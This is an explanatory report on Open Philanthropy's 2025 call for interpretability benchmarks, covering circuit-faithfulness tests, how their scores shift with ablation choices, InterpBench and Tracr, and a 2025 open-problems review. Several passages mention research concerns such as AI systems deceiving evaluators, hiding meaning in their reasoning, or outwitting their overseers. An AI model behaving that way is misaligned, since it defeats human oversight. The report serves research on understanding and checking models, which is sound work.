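# Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for interpretability benchmarks

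## The 2025 call and the dispute over evidence behind it

On 6 February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for grants in technical AI safety, which includes work on keeping AI systems from pursuing goals that nobody gave them. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and had more available if enough good applications came in. The *Request for Proposals* covered 21 research areas, including benchmarks for interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside a neural network. A benchmark here is a fixed set of tasks that a good method of explanation should be able to solve. Open Philanthropy wanted these benchmarks because it believed the field had no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

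### The funder and the call

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook and Asana). It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025, after the call had closed, it renamed itself Coefficient Giving but kept the same mission. It linked the new name to a plan to advise many more donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped the two give away over $4 billion. It says its work on AI safety began in 2015.

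Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. Staff aimed to respond within two weeks, ask promising applicants for a full plan and budget, and decide roughly two months after receiving it. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could fund anything from computing bills to a new research organisation. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but the form stayed open until 15 July for applicants told to revise and resubmit. Others could still apply late but would face a high bar. Open Philanthropy's launch announcement described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for safety funding, so the $40 million was a forecast, and final spending could differ.

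Open Philanthropy grouped the 21 areas into five clusters: adversarial attacks on models, sophisticated misbehaviour such as deceiving evaluators, model transparency, theoretical approaches to trust, and a few other areas. Two worries shaped its choice of areas. One was that AI agents of roughly human ability might soon hold real influence in business, government or the military while having goals that conflict with their developers' goals. The other was about systems far beyond human ability. Most current safety techniques rely on the AI being unable to outwit its overseers, and Open Philanthropy wanted research that might remain useful once AI systems could outwit them.

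The funder hoped that a more rigorous science of AI cognition would improve the methods for shaping and monitoring near-human agents. With superhuman systems, people would need a way to predict how a model will act in untested settings, and the funder named reading the model's internal structure and purely theoretical prediction as candidates. Model transparency fails at either use if the account of the internals is wrong. Benchmarks were one of seven areas in the model transparency cluster. The funder did not give them the star that marked its favourites or the dagger that marked areas facing a high bar.

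### What it means to explain a network

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, tends to continue the unfinished sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The model turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Components called attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones, and others, called MLPs, process the information at each word separately. Researchers call the numbers at any point in this process activations.

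A feature is a variable that the network represents in its activations, such as "this name has already appeared". A circuit is the subset of components and connections that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed that a circuit of 26 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 explains how the model picks Mary over John. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

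Researchers check such a claim with a causal intervention. In one kind, called patching, they run the model on a sentence with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and save the activation of one head. They then run the model on the John and Mary sentence and replace the head's activation at the same place with the saved one. If the model's preference for Mary collapses, that head was carrying information the behaviour depends on.

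An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes internally, not just what it outputs. "Find the name that occurs only once" and "find the name that is repeated, then rule it out" give the same answer on every sentence of this type, so you can't tell from the outputs which one GPT-2 uses, if either. Finding out requires intervening on the network's internals, and researchers did not agree on how to do that.

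### Tests on offer before 2025

The funder's guide to the 21 areas, which Coefficient Giving still hosts, cites four works as evidence of the lack of consensus. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), which circulated as a preprint from January 2023, presents the most general test among them. The researchers worry that interpretability methods will produce "just-so" stories with no connection to the model's workings. They propose writing the explanation as a small program, specifying which group of neurons carries each of its variables, and then making matching interventions on the program and the network.

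Their worked example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious program checks each pair and compares the results. For the input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. In another input, square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, the second pair does match. Copying only that second-pair result into the first run gives the program two matching pairs and changes its answer to True. If the neurons assigned to the second pair carry that result, copying their values from the second run into the first should change the network's answer as well.

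Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. Their score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps on which program and network give the same output. A network they built by hand to follow the program passes every time. With a trained network somebody has to find the right assignment of variables to neurons, and the weights offer no hint of it. In Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an introduction to this line of work, the researchers concede that testing the wrong hypotheses can mean missing structure that is actually there. (Open Philanthropy has paid for research of this kind. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for work led by Atticus Geiger, and the team thanks the funder for a grant in the preprint, *Causal Abstraction* (2023).)

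Lawrence Chan and colleagues had made the complaint about standards more bluntly in *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 forum post from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research. They wrote that researchers relied on ad hoc methods, so judging any single result required a deep understanding of both the explanation and the thing explained. Their test swaps activations in ways that should preserve the model's behavior if a hypothesis is correct. The tester replaces every activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with its value on a random other input. Activations that supposedly carry a feature get values from other inputs that have the same value for that feature. For example, if a component records only whether the first number in the input exceeds 3, its values on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable. The tester makes all the permitted swaps together, working back from the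 output, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

Even explanations that Redwood's own team had worked out did not recover all of a model's performance. One explained how a small model checks whether brackets balance. On a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled, pairs of the team's claims recovered 88% and 84%, and all three claims together recovered 72%. The other explained induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by predicting B after A if B followed A earlier. The simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered 35%. The team raised this to 86% by letting information flow along more routes and treating three heads as special cases.

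Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the test can be fooled. It cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data, and an explanation can look complete while omitting a component that works against the behaviour. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, was much more critical in a later review under the post. Shlegeris still thought the metric was the most reasonable one available, but considered the work's main product to be negative results and suspected that few people had adopted the test partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Shlegeris preferred to judge methods by their performance on practical tasks, since faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models now seemed infeasible. Another commenter replied that the test had worked decently on toy and tiny models, which fits the examples given but does not resolve Shlegeris's doubt about models beyond toy ones.

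Redwood also produced a simpler relative of the test. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, drop any claim about what each part computes and ask only where the computation happens. A hypothesis is a list of routes through the network from input to output. The tester sends the real input along the listed routes and a different input along all the others, and compares the result with the intact model's. The score is

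proportion explained = (1 − average unexplained effect ÷ average total effect) × 100%

where the unexplained effect is the change in output during the test, and the total effect is the change when every route under study receives the other input.

They too tried it on induction in a two-layer model. The minimal account scored 28.2%, and three rounds of added routes raised that to 48.6%, 55.2% and finally 73.5%. They also found evidence that one "induction head" repeated earlier words whether or not they fit the pattern. Comparing the 73.5% with the 86% from causal scrubbing doesn't show whose final account is better, because the teams used different selections of text and different tests.

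Another experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrates the disagreement. They gave GPT-2 a phrase ending in a number and a hyphen, such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model completes with another number 88.1% of the time. When they added random noise to the input of one head, the figure fell to 82.5%. When they patched in that head's value from the same phrase with a different number, it stayed at 88.0%. They guessed that the head helps the model recognise that a number is present, information that noise can destroy but a swap between numbers can't. The two methods therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the head is part of the mechanism. The researchers wrote that without a ground truth, a correct explanation known in advance, nobody could say conclusively which method gave the truer picture.

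### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) systematically studied this problem in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They held other researchers' published circuits fixed and varied the test.

The usual test keeps the circuit running and switches off, or ablates, the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues count six decisions in that:

- how finely to divide the network
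- whether to switch off whole components, single connections or complete routes
- what value to put in place of the real one
- whether to act at every word position or only at some
- whether to start from the real sentence and destroy information, or from an altered one and restore it
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

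The replacement value matters a good deal. Setting an activation to zero deletes everything in it. Replacing it with its average over many sentences, or with its value on another sentence (resampling), removes only what varies between sentences. In every IOI sentence, a name should come next, so averaging and resampling preserve that information, but zeroing deletes it.

Wang and colleagues had scored their circuit by the share of the model's preference that it recovers, where the preference is the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John". If the full model's preference is 4 and the circuit's is 3 (invented figures), the circuit gets 75%. A circuit preference of 5 would give 125%, and −1, meaning "John" gets the higher score, would give −25%. Wang and colleagues reported 87%. Miller and colleagues then changed the test one design choice at a time.

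| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Switch off connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Fill in resampled values instead of averages | Lower; statistically clear only for whole components |
| Switch off at every word position instead of specific ones | Consistently lower |
| Average over a larger set of three-name sentences | Higher as the set grows |
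| Use "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

The circuit scored above 100% under some combinations and below 0% under others. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, which used connections and specific word positions, gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

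The last row of the table, the order of averaging and taking percentages, can change the result substantially, as an invented example shows. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. If the preferences are averaged first, the circuit recovers 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. If percentages are taken first, the scores are 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. In the real data, a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's preference was close to zero. Scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned a range of up to 50 points. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that this metric allowed such cancellation.

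The scores of two other circuits also depended on whether ablation used averages or resampling. One circuit completes the documentation of a Python function in a four-layer model, and its score on connections was much better with averages. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. Ablating the whole network with averages leaves accuracy near 33%, the rate for guessing. Resampling gives 0%, because the substituted athlete always plays a different sport and the model answers for that athlete. The circuit itself also scored 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues note that this low score doesn't refute the original researchers, who wanted to find where recall happens and had not claimed a full circuit.

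This evidence alone does not show that the circuits are wrong. The most useful part of the paper is a toy case where the right answer is known. Tracr is a tool that compiles a short program directly into the weights of a tiny network. One such network reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. One connection runs from the input to an attention head, and the only information the program uses from it is each letter's position.

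A circuit that omits this connection passes when tested by resampling but fails when tested with zeros. Resampling replaces the connection's value with its value on another string, such as z, w, w, y, x. The letters differ, but the third letter is still third, so the position information is preserved and the output doesn't change. Replacing the value with zeros removes the position information, and the network can no longer perform the task.

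The two tests differ in whether they count working out positions as part of the task, and neither is wrong. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit. Some choices do have a right answer in their view. A circuit made of connections should be tested by cutting connections, and a circuit that specifies word positions should be tested at those positions. For the other choices, they ask researchers to report the procedure exactly and to decide which task they expect the circuit to perform.

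This also affects methods that search for circuits automatically. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested three such methods on two Tracr networks, and none fully recovered the circuit treated as correct. That circuit was the one required under zeroing, but the methods searched by resampling or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues scored against the circuit required under resampling, and adapted two of the methods to rank connections instead of components, all three recovered it perfectly. The 'correct' circuit therefore depended on how researchers chose to switch off parts of the network, even though its program was known line by line.

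## What the funder asked benchmark builders to do

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the 21 areas, gives benchmarks only one paragraph of argument, two example projects and two optional criteria. It first complains that interpretability progress "has been plagued by a lack of consensus" on how to measure it and on how much evidence a claim about a model's internal computation needs.

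Open Philanthropy's guide described research on models that encode hidden meaning in their written reasoning as neglected, but it did not say the same of interpretability benchmarks. That claim would have been hard to defend, since *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a new benchmark and named four others: RAVEL, ORION, CausalGym and FIND. The field still lacked a test that most people accepted. *MIB*, a benchmark released in 2025, stated that until then there had been no standard way to compare methods for locating the important components of a network.

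The funder wrote that similar debates about AI capabilities had led to high-quality capability benchmarks, which gave everyone a standard measure of progress and a clear target. It wanted the same for "intermediate progress" in understanding model internals, so proposals did not have to test for complete understanding.

The analogy is imperfect because nobody has settled the right answers about how a trained network works. Examiners settle the answers to a bar exam before any model sees the questions, and a programming task can come with checks that the finished program must pass. Someone building an interpretability benchmark has to find an answer key before writing any questions.

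Open Philanthropy was also dissatisfied with capability tests, which makes them a slightly odd model for interpretability benchmarks. A field can have plenty of questions with correct answers and still fail to measure what people care about. In a separate 2025 call, Open Philanthropy argued that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". In an earlier call, which offered $0.3 million to $3 million per grant for benchmarks of AI agents, it complained that almost no existing benchmark tried to measure how far agents get on the difficult, open-ended tasks of most professions.

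The funder invited two kinds of project that work around the lack of known correct explanations. In the first, benchmark builders replace the question "is this explanation correct?" with something easier to check. In the second, they build networks whose correct explanations they already know.

### Turning a goal into a test

In the first kind of project, the applicant argues for an intermediate goal for interpretability research and then turns it into a benchmark. The goal can come from theory or from a practical use. Open Philanthropy cited Arora et al., Huang et al. and Karvonen et al. for goals from theory, and Li et al. for goals from practical use.

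Arora's benchmark, CausalGym, is a collection of linguistic tasks. Gupta and colleagues say it scores methods on how well they find specific linear features in language models. A linear feature is one that the model stores as a direction in its activations. For example, if a method has found the direction for "the subject is plural", pushing the activations along it should make the model continue "The dog" with "walk" instead of "walks".

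Huang's benchmark, RAVEL, consists of prompts about named entities whose attributes can vary independently, and it tests whether a method can isolate one attribute from the others. In a hypothetical example, a method that has isolated a city's country should let a researcher change the model's answer about which country the city is in without changing its answer about which language people speak there. If both answers change, the method has found something broader than the country attribute.

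Karvonen and colleagues also made SAEBench, which the funder recommends elsewhere in the guide. SAEBench is a set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

For practical uses, the funder again cited Li and colleagues as an example of turning a project's performance measure into a reproducible benchmark. The guide's area on unlearning shows how such a test can work. A developer tries to remove a set of facts from a model. An attacker then receives the model's weights and some of the removed facts, and tries by any means to recover the rest. If the attacker succeeds, the facts were never removed from the weights. Open Philanthropy said it would welcome an interpretability-based unlearning method that scored well on this test.

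Practical tasks are attractive because they can be scored without agreement about circuits or features, and Shlegeris had already argued for judging methods by them. But a method can do well on a task for reasons unrelated to the explanation that inspired it, and a correct explanation may not help with the task. CausalGym and RAVEL test explanations more directly, but they check where a model stores a piece of information and leave much of what the model does with it untested.

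### Building networks with a known answer

The funder modeled the second kind of project on *InterpBench*. Gupta and colleagues started from the problem that no one can validate a test of circuits without knowing some true circuits. Tracr supplies true circuits, but its compiled networks look nothing like trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero. A method tuned on compiled networks might be useless on trained ones.

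So they used the compiled network as a template and trained a more ordinary network to copy its internal workings. One of their programs is the "x"-counting one from the previous section, and they knew what every attention head and MLP in its compiled network did. They set up an untrained network with the same layers but more attention heads, up to four per layer where Tracr usually needs one or two. They matched each working head in the template to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The remaining heads had no assigned job.

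The training method, interchange intervention training, comes from earlier work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. It turns the swap that Geiger's group used for testing explanations into a training signal. At each step the trainer runs a base input through the template and the new network, makes matching swaps in the two with values from a second input, and penalises any difference between the outputs. Written out, the penalty is

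Σ Loss( template's output after the swap, new network's output after the matching swap )

summed over pairs of inputs. A further penalty applies when the new network gets the ordinary, unswapped task wrong.

This leaves a loophole, because the trainer never swaps the values of components that have no assigned job. Gupta and colleagues illustrate it with a network of three nodes that should compute 3x + 2, where only one node belongs to the circuit. To use invented details, suppose the output is the sum of the three nodes, and the first computes 3x + 2, the second x and the third −x. The second and third cancel, so the network is always right, and swapping the first node's value always has the predicted effect. But if the network runs on x = 1, where the answer is 5, and the second node is given its value from x = 4, the output becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, even though the second node was supposed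 to have no effect.

Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole with a variant they call strict interchange intervention training. It also swaps the unassigned components and penalises the network whenever the output moves away from the correct one:

Σ Loss( correct output for the base input, new network's output after swapping an unassigned component )

They trained each of their 16 main models until it passed every swap of both kinds on a held-out set of inputs. Training a network usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

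The collection has 86 networks. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, 26 of which the team generated by prompting GPT-4, while the other 59 came from an existing collection. The last does the John and Mary task with a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed: find the repeated name, pass it on, and raise the score of every name except that one. In GPT-2 this is a hypothesis about what the model does. In the *InterpBench* network it is what the researchers trained the network to do. (Grants from AI Safety Support and the Long-Term Future Fund supported three of the four researchers, and the AI safety organisation FAR AI provided computing power. The work predates the 2025 call.)

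In networks trained the ordinary way, components outside the circuit often affected the output, but in the strict variant they had little effect. That held when the researchers replaced activations with values from other inputs or with averages, but not when they used zeros. This isn't surprising, because strict training allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which zeroing would remove. Gupta and colleagues accept that the result may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but they also note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The problem Miller and colleagues described therefore remains in a milder form, even though the builder chose the circuit.

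The researchers also checked whether the strict networks resemble ordinary trained ones. For the "x"-counting task, the weights of one MLP in the strict network had a distribution close to that of a normally trained network and far from that of the compiled one. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, they ran an automatic circuit finder, ACDC, on the strict, normally trained and compiled networks and replaced the components it rejected with averages. The strict networks' accuracy tracked the normally trained networks' accuracy more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did.

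### How the scoring works

A method is easy to score when the real circuit is known. In an invented example, a network has 10 candidate connections, 3 of which belong to the real circuit. A method returns 4 connections, 2 of which are real. Its recall, the share of the real connections that it found, is 2/3. Its precision, the share of the connections it returned that are real, is 2/4, or 1/2. Its false-positive rate, the share of the 7 irrelevant connections that it included, is 2/7.

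Most methods have a setting that controls how many connections they return. Suppose a looser setting returns 7 connections, including all 3 real ones. Recall rises to 1 and the false-positive rate rises to 4/7. *InterpBench* summarises the trade-off by plotting recall against the false-positive rate across settings and measuring the area under the curve. If we join the two invented points to the corners of the graph with straight lines, the area is 16/21, or about 0.76. Guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

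Gupta and colleagues scored five methods this way on the 16 main networks.

| Method | How it chooses | Compared with ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intervenes on connections and keeps those that matter to the output | – |
| Subnetwork probing on components | Learns which components to mask | Worse |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections to mask | Worse |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates effects from gradients (the output's sensitivity to tiny changes) | Worse |
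| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Same idea, with gradients from ten samples | No significant difference |

The researchers put the most emphasis on the comparison between ACDC and component masking. Earlier tests, which relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found the two about equally good. On *InterpBench*, ACDC did clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen component-masking score about 74% of the time.

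Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Both kinds of masking and plain attribution patching rely on gradients, while ACDC does not, so some of ACDC's lead may come from how the networks were made. The integrated-gradients method also uses gradients and still did well, so small gradients don't cause every such method to perform badly.

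This also weakens one of the researchers' arguments for the benchmark. They concede that a good score may not carry over to large language models, because their networks are very small and do one task each. But they argue that a bad score should, since a method that fails on such easy cases will not give faithful results on the best models. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a gradient method could fail here because of an oddity in how these networks were trained and still work on a network without it.

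### What the funder wanted done differently

Open Philanthropy listed two "nice-to-have" criteria for projects of this second kind. Unlike most of the other areas, the benchmarks area had no eligibility conditions, so a proposal could meet neither criterion and still qualify.

The first criterion is realistic internal structure. *InterpBench* assumes that a separate component carries out each part of the algorithm. Real networks may not divide the work this way. One head could do two jobs at once, each in a different part of its activations, and a method that could separate the two would be an advance. It would not score higher on *InterpBench* for doing so, because the answer key lists whole components and the connections between them. The funder wanted builders to impose as little as possible on the network and leave much of the structure "up to the model". Solving such a benchmark might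 take new insight, whereas a tidy benchmark tends to reward the assumptions already built into popular methods.

This is hard to do. Gupta and colleagues know where each step happens because their training forced it to happen there. If a builder trained a network only on the program's inputs and outputs, nothing would constrain its internal structure, but the builder wouldn't know which algorithm it had learned or where each step happened, since different algorithms can give the same outputs. The funder named no technique for solving this problem. Gupta and colleagues had already suggested a step in the right direction, which is to assign variables to subspaces (sets of directions within a component's activations) instead of to whole heads. Builders could then test methods that look inside a component, though they would still be choosing the location.

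The other criterion is realistic algorithms. Open Philanthropy admitted that nobody knows what algorithms real networks use. It thought that what researchers understand about language modelling could help them pick better tasks, and it called training a model on many algorithms at the same time a natural extension of *InterpBench*, the benchmark it used as its example. Gupta and colleagues had also listed this extension. Each of their networks performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied way of finding features, exist largely to deal with superposition, so the researchers left them out of the tests.

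### Where benchmarks stood among the funder's priorities

Of the 21 areas, eight had a star, three had a dagger, and ten, including benchmarks, had neither. Open Philanthropy asked applicants choosing between areas to pick a starred one if they could, so someone undecided between building a benchmark and putting interpretability to practical use had a reason to choose the second, which was starred. The missing star is weak evidence of how much benchmarks matter, because the funder warned in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the main document of the call, that its list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew and was not a list of the objectively most important research.

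Applicants who wanted to work on evaluation could also propose projects on applying white-box techniques (those that use a model's internals), the one starred area in the transparency cluster. These projects had to compare the strongest available white-box and black-box methods. Open Philanthropy gave examples where using the internals had not helped. Durmus and colleagues tried to reduce bias by adjusting a model's SAE features and did no better than with careful prompting. Wu and Hilton found that a black-box sampling method beat one based on activations at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The funder also preferred projects in this area whose measurements could become reproducible benchmarks.

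For activation monitoring, Open Philanthropy asked for rigorous benchmarks of probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations to detect, for example, false statements. Applicants had to compare their methods with strong alternatives. These could include fine-tuning the model itself as a classifier when labelled examples are plentiful, or prompting a model when they are scarce. A probe that performed worse than the alternative could still be useful if combining the two worked better than the alternative alone.

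For research on estimating rare misbehaviour, the funder suggested choosing events that are rare but still common enough to count by brute force. Researchers can then check more sophisticated estimates against the count. Counting takes time and computing power, but it doesn't require building a special network.

In the area on finding feature representations, the funder's two wishes are in tension. The funder asked researchers with a new technique to compare it with existing ones on whichever SAEBench tests suited it. It also required them to guard against probes that detect a feature the model never learned to represent. As checks, it suggested training the same probe on shuffled labels or on activations from a suitably randomised model. If the probe does nearly as well in either case, its original success is weak evidence that the model represents the feature.

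Yet in the same list Open Philanthropy warned against "hill-climbing", which means raising an established score by making small changes to an existing technique. It worried that researchers would crowd into a small part of the field. Thoughtful modifications of SAEs could still qualify, but other things being equal it preferred proposals that departed further from existing methods. It had a similar worry about toy models. One small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered had become a popular test bed, and Open Philanthropy wanted many more such networks so that researchers would not end up fitting their methods to that one and similar ones.

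A benchmark that sets a clear target encourages hill-climbing. In its passage on benchmarks, the funder presented targets only as a benefit and did not discuss this effect. Setting a target is compatible with avoiding hill-climbing if researchers use the benchmark to check new ideas and don't make the score the purpose of their work, but a funder has limited control over that once a leaderboard exists.

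## The January 2025 review that also asked for better tests

On 27 January 2025, ten days before Open Philanthropy's call, 29 researchers published a review of their field's unsolved problems on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), they complained that researchers often accept explanations of neural networks without testing them properly, and they named benchmarks as one remedy.

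Six of the 29 authors worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Others came from institutions including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and Tel Aviv University. According to the post announcing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the text is Apollo's synthesis of the authors' views and may not match the view of any one of them. The review is therefore decent evidence of what a large part of the field could endorse, but weaker evidence of any one author's beliefs. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025, with the passages on testing nearly unchanged.

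### Explanations as hypotheses

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. An explanation that satisfies its readers doesn't meet this definition unless it also helps with prediction or another practical goal.

The January 2025 review divides reverse engineering a neural network into three steps. Researchers first break the network into parts, such as attention heads or the features found by a sparse autoencoder. They then describe what each part does, either by looking at the inputs that activate it most or by intervening on it and watching what changes. Finally, they test whether the description is right. If it fails, they go back and look for better parts or a better description.

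The review criticizes researchers for stopping once they have described what a part of a model does. It says that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace". Both ways of describing a part can mislead. For example, patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" can reveal which parts make the difference between Rome and Paris, but not which parts make the answer a city, because the answer is a city in both runs.

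Looking at the inputs that most activate part of a model can produce an "interpretability illusion", a convincing explanation that later turns out to be false. The review cites an example from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neuron 221 in the model's last layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described events and began with a date. The top sentences from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

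The researchers then checked whether this held for other neurons. Two people judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the randomly drawn sets. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

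Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction in one dataset therefore tend to be close together and resemble each other. In another dataset, the furthest sentences come from a different region and share something else. The researchers did find evidence that some directions track a concept across datasets, so some neurons may well have a stable meaning, but ten striking sentences from one dataset aren't enough to show that a particular neuron does.

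### Ways to test an explanation

Many researchers check a description by producing another with a different method and comparing the two. Sharkey and colleagues say a mismatch invalidates the hypothesis, which seems too quick. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got conflicting answers about one attention head from two kinds of intervention, and nobody could say which to believe. The review lists six other forms of validation, which test quite different things.

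The mildest test is predicting activations. A person or an AI model reads the description "song titles" and guesses how strongly the neuron will respond to new sentences. For neuron 221, this would expose the mistake if the new sentences came from Wikipedia, but probably not if they came from Quora. Even perfect predictions would show only what activates the neuron, not what the network uses it for. Predicting what happens when someone switches the neuron off helps show its use, though the result can depend on how they switch it off, as Miller and colleagues found with circuits.

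A good explanation should also predict unusual failures. Hilton and colleagues explained why a game-playing agent sometimes missed rewards, and other researchers have used explanations to design inputs that fool a network. These predictions are unlikely to succeed by luck, because most inputs don't cause failures. Still, someone could be right about one flaw and wrong about the rest of the mechanism.

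Another way to test an explanation is to build a replacement part from it. Cammarata and colleagues did this with the parts of an image network that detect curves. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, cite work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who replaced parts of a small network that does modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) with idealised versions. The swap can improve the network's performance, which Lindner and colleagues consider strong evidence for the explanation. But a replacement could do the same job as the original in a different way, so this method is a better test of what a part does than of how it works.

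Of the six, only testing against ground truth lets someone compare an explanation with the correct one. The drawback is that the network's algorithm is already known, so nobody needs the explanation. A good result is evidence about the method, but the tester has to argue separately that the method will also work on networks people want to understand.

Researchers can also use an explanation for practical tasks. Templeton and colleagues edited a large language model based on their interpretation of it, and its behaviour changed predictably. Farrell and colleagues tried to use sparse autoencoder features to remove knowledge from a model and found that the features didn't quite match human concepts. So practical work can support a description or expose its flaws. But a demonstration on a task the researchers chose themselves is weak evidence of whether another method would have worked better.

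Sharkey and colleagues therefore set the highest standard for interpretability methods as beating relevant alternatives on real tasks that were not cherry-picked. They report that the methods had not proved consistently useful in such comparisons. Without these comparisons, they argue, researchers may drift towards methods that do well only on simple tasks and in the best case. Results on the later benchmark *MIB* show why the alternatives matter, since sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons for locating a task's variables. However, like any practical task, this standard measures whether a method is useful more directly than whether its explanations are true.

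### Shared networks and benchmarks

The review attributes poor validation partly to the time and mental effort that validation takes, and proposes two ways to reduce both. One is for researchers to agree on "model organisms", networks that many groups study in depth, as biologists do with fruit flies and mice. (Elsewhere in AI safety, the phrase usually means models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.) Groups working on the same network can check each other's results and reuse each other's tools.

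An ideal model organism would be open source, cheap to run and representative of many other networks. Other researchers should be able to repeat its training on open data, and there should be several copies trained from different random starting points to help show whether an explanation holds generally or only for one training run. Sharkey and colleagues write that the field had not agreed on any such network and mostly used ones that met only some of these criteria, such as GPT-2 and the modular addition network. GPT-2 does not meet the open data criterion because OpenAI never released its training data.

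Researchers who study the same network can still disagree about it. The review notes that Chughtai (its second author), Stander and Wu each led work that explained the same phenomenon differently. This arguably favours shared networks, since the conflict would have been much harder to notice if each group had studied a different one.

The review's other proposal is benchmarks, which test whole methods, whereas the six forms of validation mostly test single explanations. The review says that benchmarks have brought incremental improvements elsewhere in machine learning and that comparison with ground truth is one desirable feature. It lists existing benchmarks, including InterpBench, but says little about how to design a better one. Benchmarks need checking too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) later tested SAEBench, partly against synthetic cases with known answers,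 and advised researchers to stop using two of its measures.

### Compiling a program into a network

Tracr, the compiler that supplied the known circuits in earlier sections, starts from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer (the type of network that GPT-2 is). The program that tracks the fraction of letters that are "x" has three steps:

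- mark each letter 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't
- at each position, select that position and all earlier ones
- average the marks over the selected positions

For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler turns operations on single letters into MLPs, and operations that move information between positions into attention heads. It gives every variable its own place in the list of numbers the network carries at each position. Here the list has 14 places: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the fraction.

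It then calculates the weights directly, with no training. The MLP's weights make it write 1 in the mark's place whenever the letter is "x". The head's weights give a high score to the positions the program selects and a low score to the others, and the compiler multiplies these scores by 100. A transformer converts scores into shares of attention as follows:

share of position j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all positions

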